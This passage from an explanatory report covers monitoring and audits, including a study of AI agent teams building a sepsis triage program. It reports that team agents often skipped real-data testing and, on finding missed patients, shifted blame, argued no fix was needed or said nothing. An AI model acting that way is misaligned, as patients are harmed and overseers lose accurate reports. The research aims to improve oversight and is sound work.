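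Alarm thresholds also need to be high enough that false alarms don't lead staff to ignore real ones. One of the operators in Gunawi and colleagues' study alerts staff only when a response takes about 10,000 times as long as normal, or 100 to 200 seconds instead of 10 to 20 milliseconds. Failing hardware often became that slow within minutes or hours. When there were more false alarms, staff had begun to ignore the real ones, and some faults went unnoticed for months.

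Someone should still read the real output on a schedule. Wu set aside 30 minutes a week to read it as a user would, with no programming allowed, and these readings kept finding more problems than the automatic checks did. He also had a language model review the previous day's output. The review found real problems, including a fabrication, but it also had a bug and once reported that a text was cut short when it wasn't. A model used this way needs the same testing as any other monitor.

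Wu then asked whether his automatic audit could have prevented the first 15 incidents. It would have prevented none and given a partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. After Wu added checks based on the incidents, the audit would at least partly block 13 of the 15 from recurring.

The zero doesn't measure how many failures the audit prevented, because a prevented failure would have left no incident for the study to include. The 13 is more useful, although it rests on Wu and Claude's own judgment. It suggests that an audit is good at stopping known problems from returning, as long as someone turns each lesson into an automatic check. In one case Wu fixed a missing line in a single program, and two days later an automated edit introduced the same mistake into eight others.

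### Problems that no agent in a team raises

Monitoring also fails when each part of a system has someone responsible for it but no one is responsible for the whole. In Azure, a storage or network fault could crash a virtual machine, and the monitor would report a fault in the computers running it. Teams then blamed one another because none had clear evidence of the cause.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues found a similar problem in teams of AI agents (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026). They asked either one agent or a team to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmers. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose how many cases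 to miss to save money.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. To find out why, the researchers had another model read the agents' records. Teams were less likely than the single agent to run the finished program on real data, so they discovered less often that it was missing patients. When an agent in a team did discover this, it was less likely to try to fix the problem. Some agents said a colleague should deal with it or argued that it didn't need fixing, and others finished their own part without mentioning it.

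Each agent kept to its assigned part, as instructed. But every part can pass its tests while the assembled program sends patients with sepsis home.

Asking the agents to review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. It worked better to make one programmer responsible for overall safety, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety requirements document. The table shows the average improvement over an ordinary team across five Claude models. The second task was to recommend news articles, where safety meant avoiding misinformation.

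| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Recommendations free of misinformation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Team with a safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with both document and lead | +31.8 | +8.5 |

The safety lead made a large difference to the sepsis program and almost none to the news recommendations. Differences in testing, discovering harm and trying to fix it accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the news task. These figures don't prove that the behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers observed them and didn't assign them at random. The document didn't lead agents to test more, so it seems to work differently, by making them more cautious in their own parts of the work.

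All the agents were Claude models, so other companies' models may behave differently. Results for one agent or one task don't reliably predict how a team will do. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of the five models on the sepsis task but the smallest, 3 points, on the news task.
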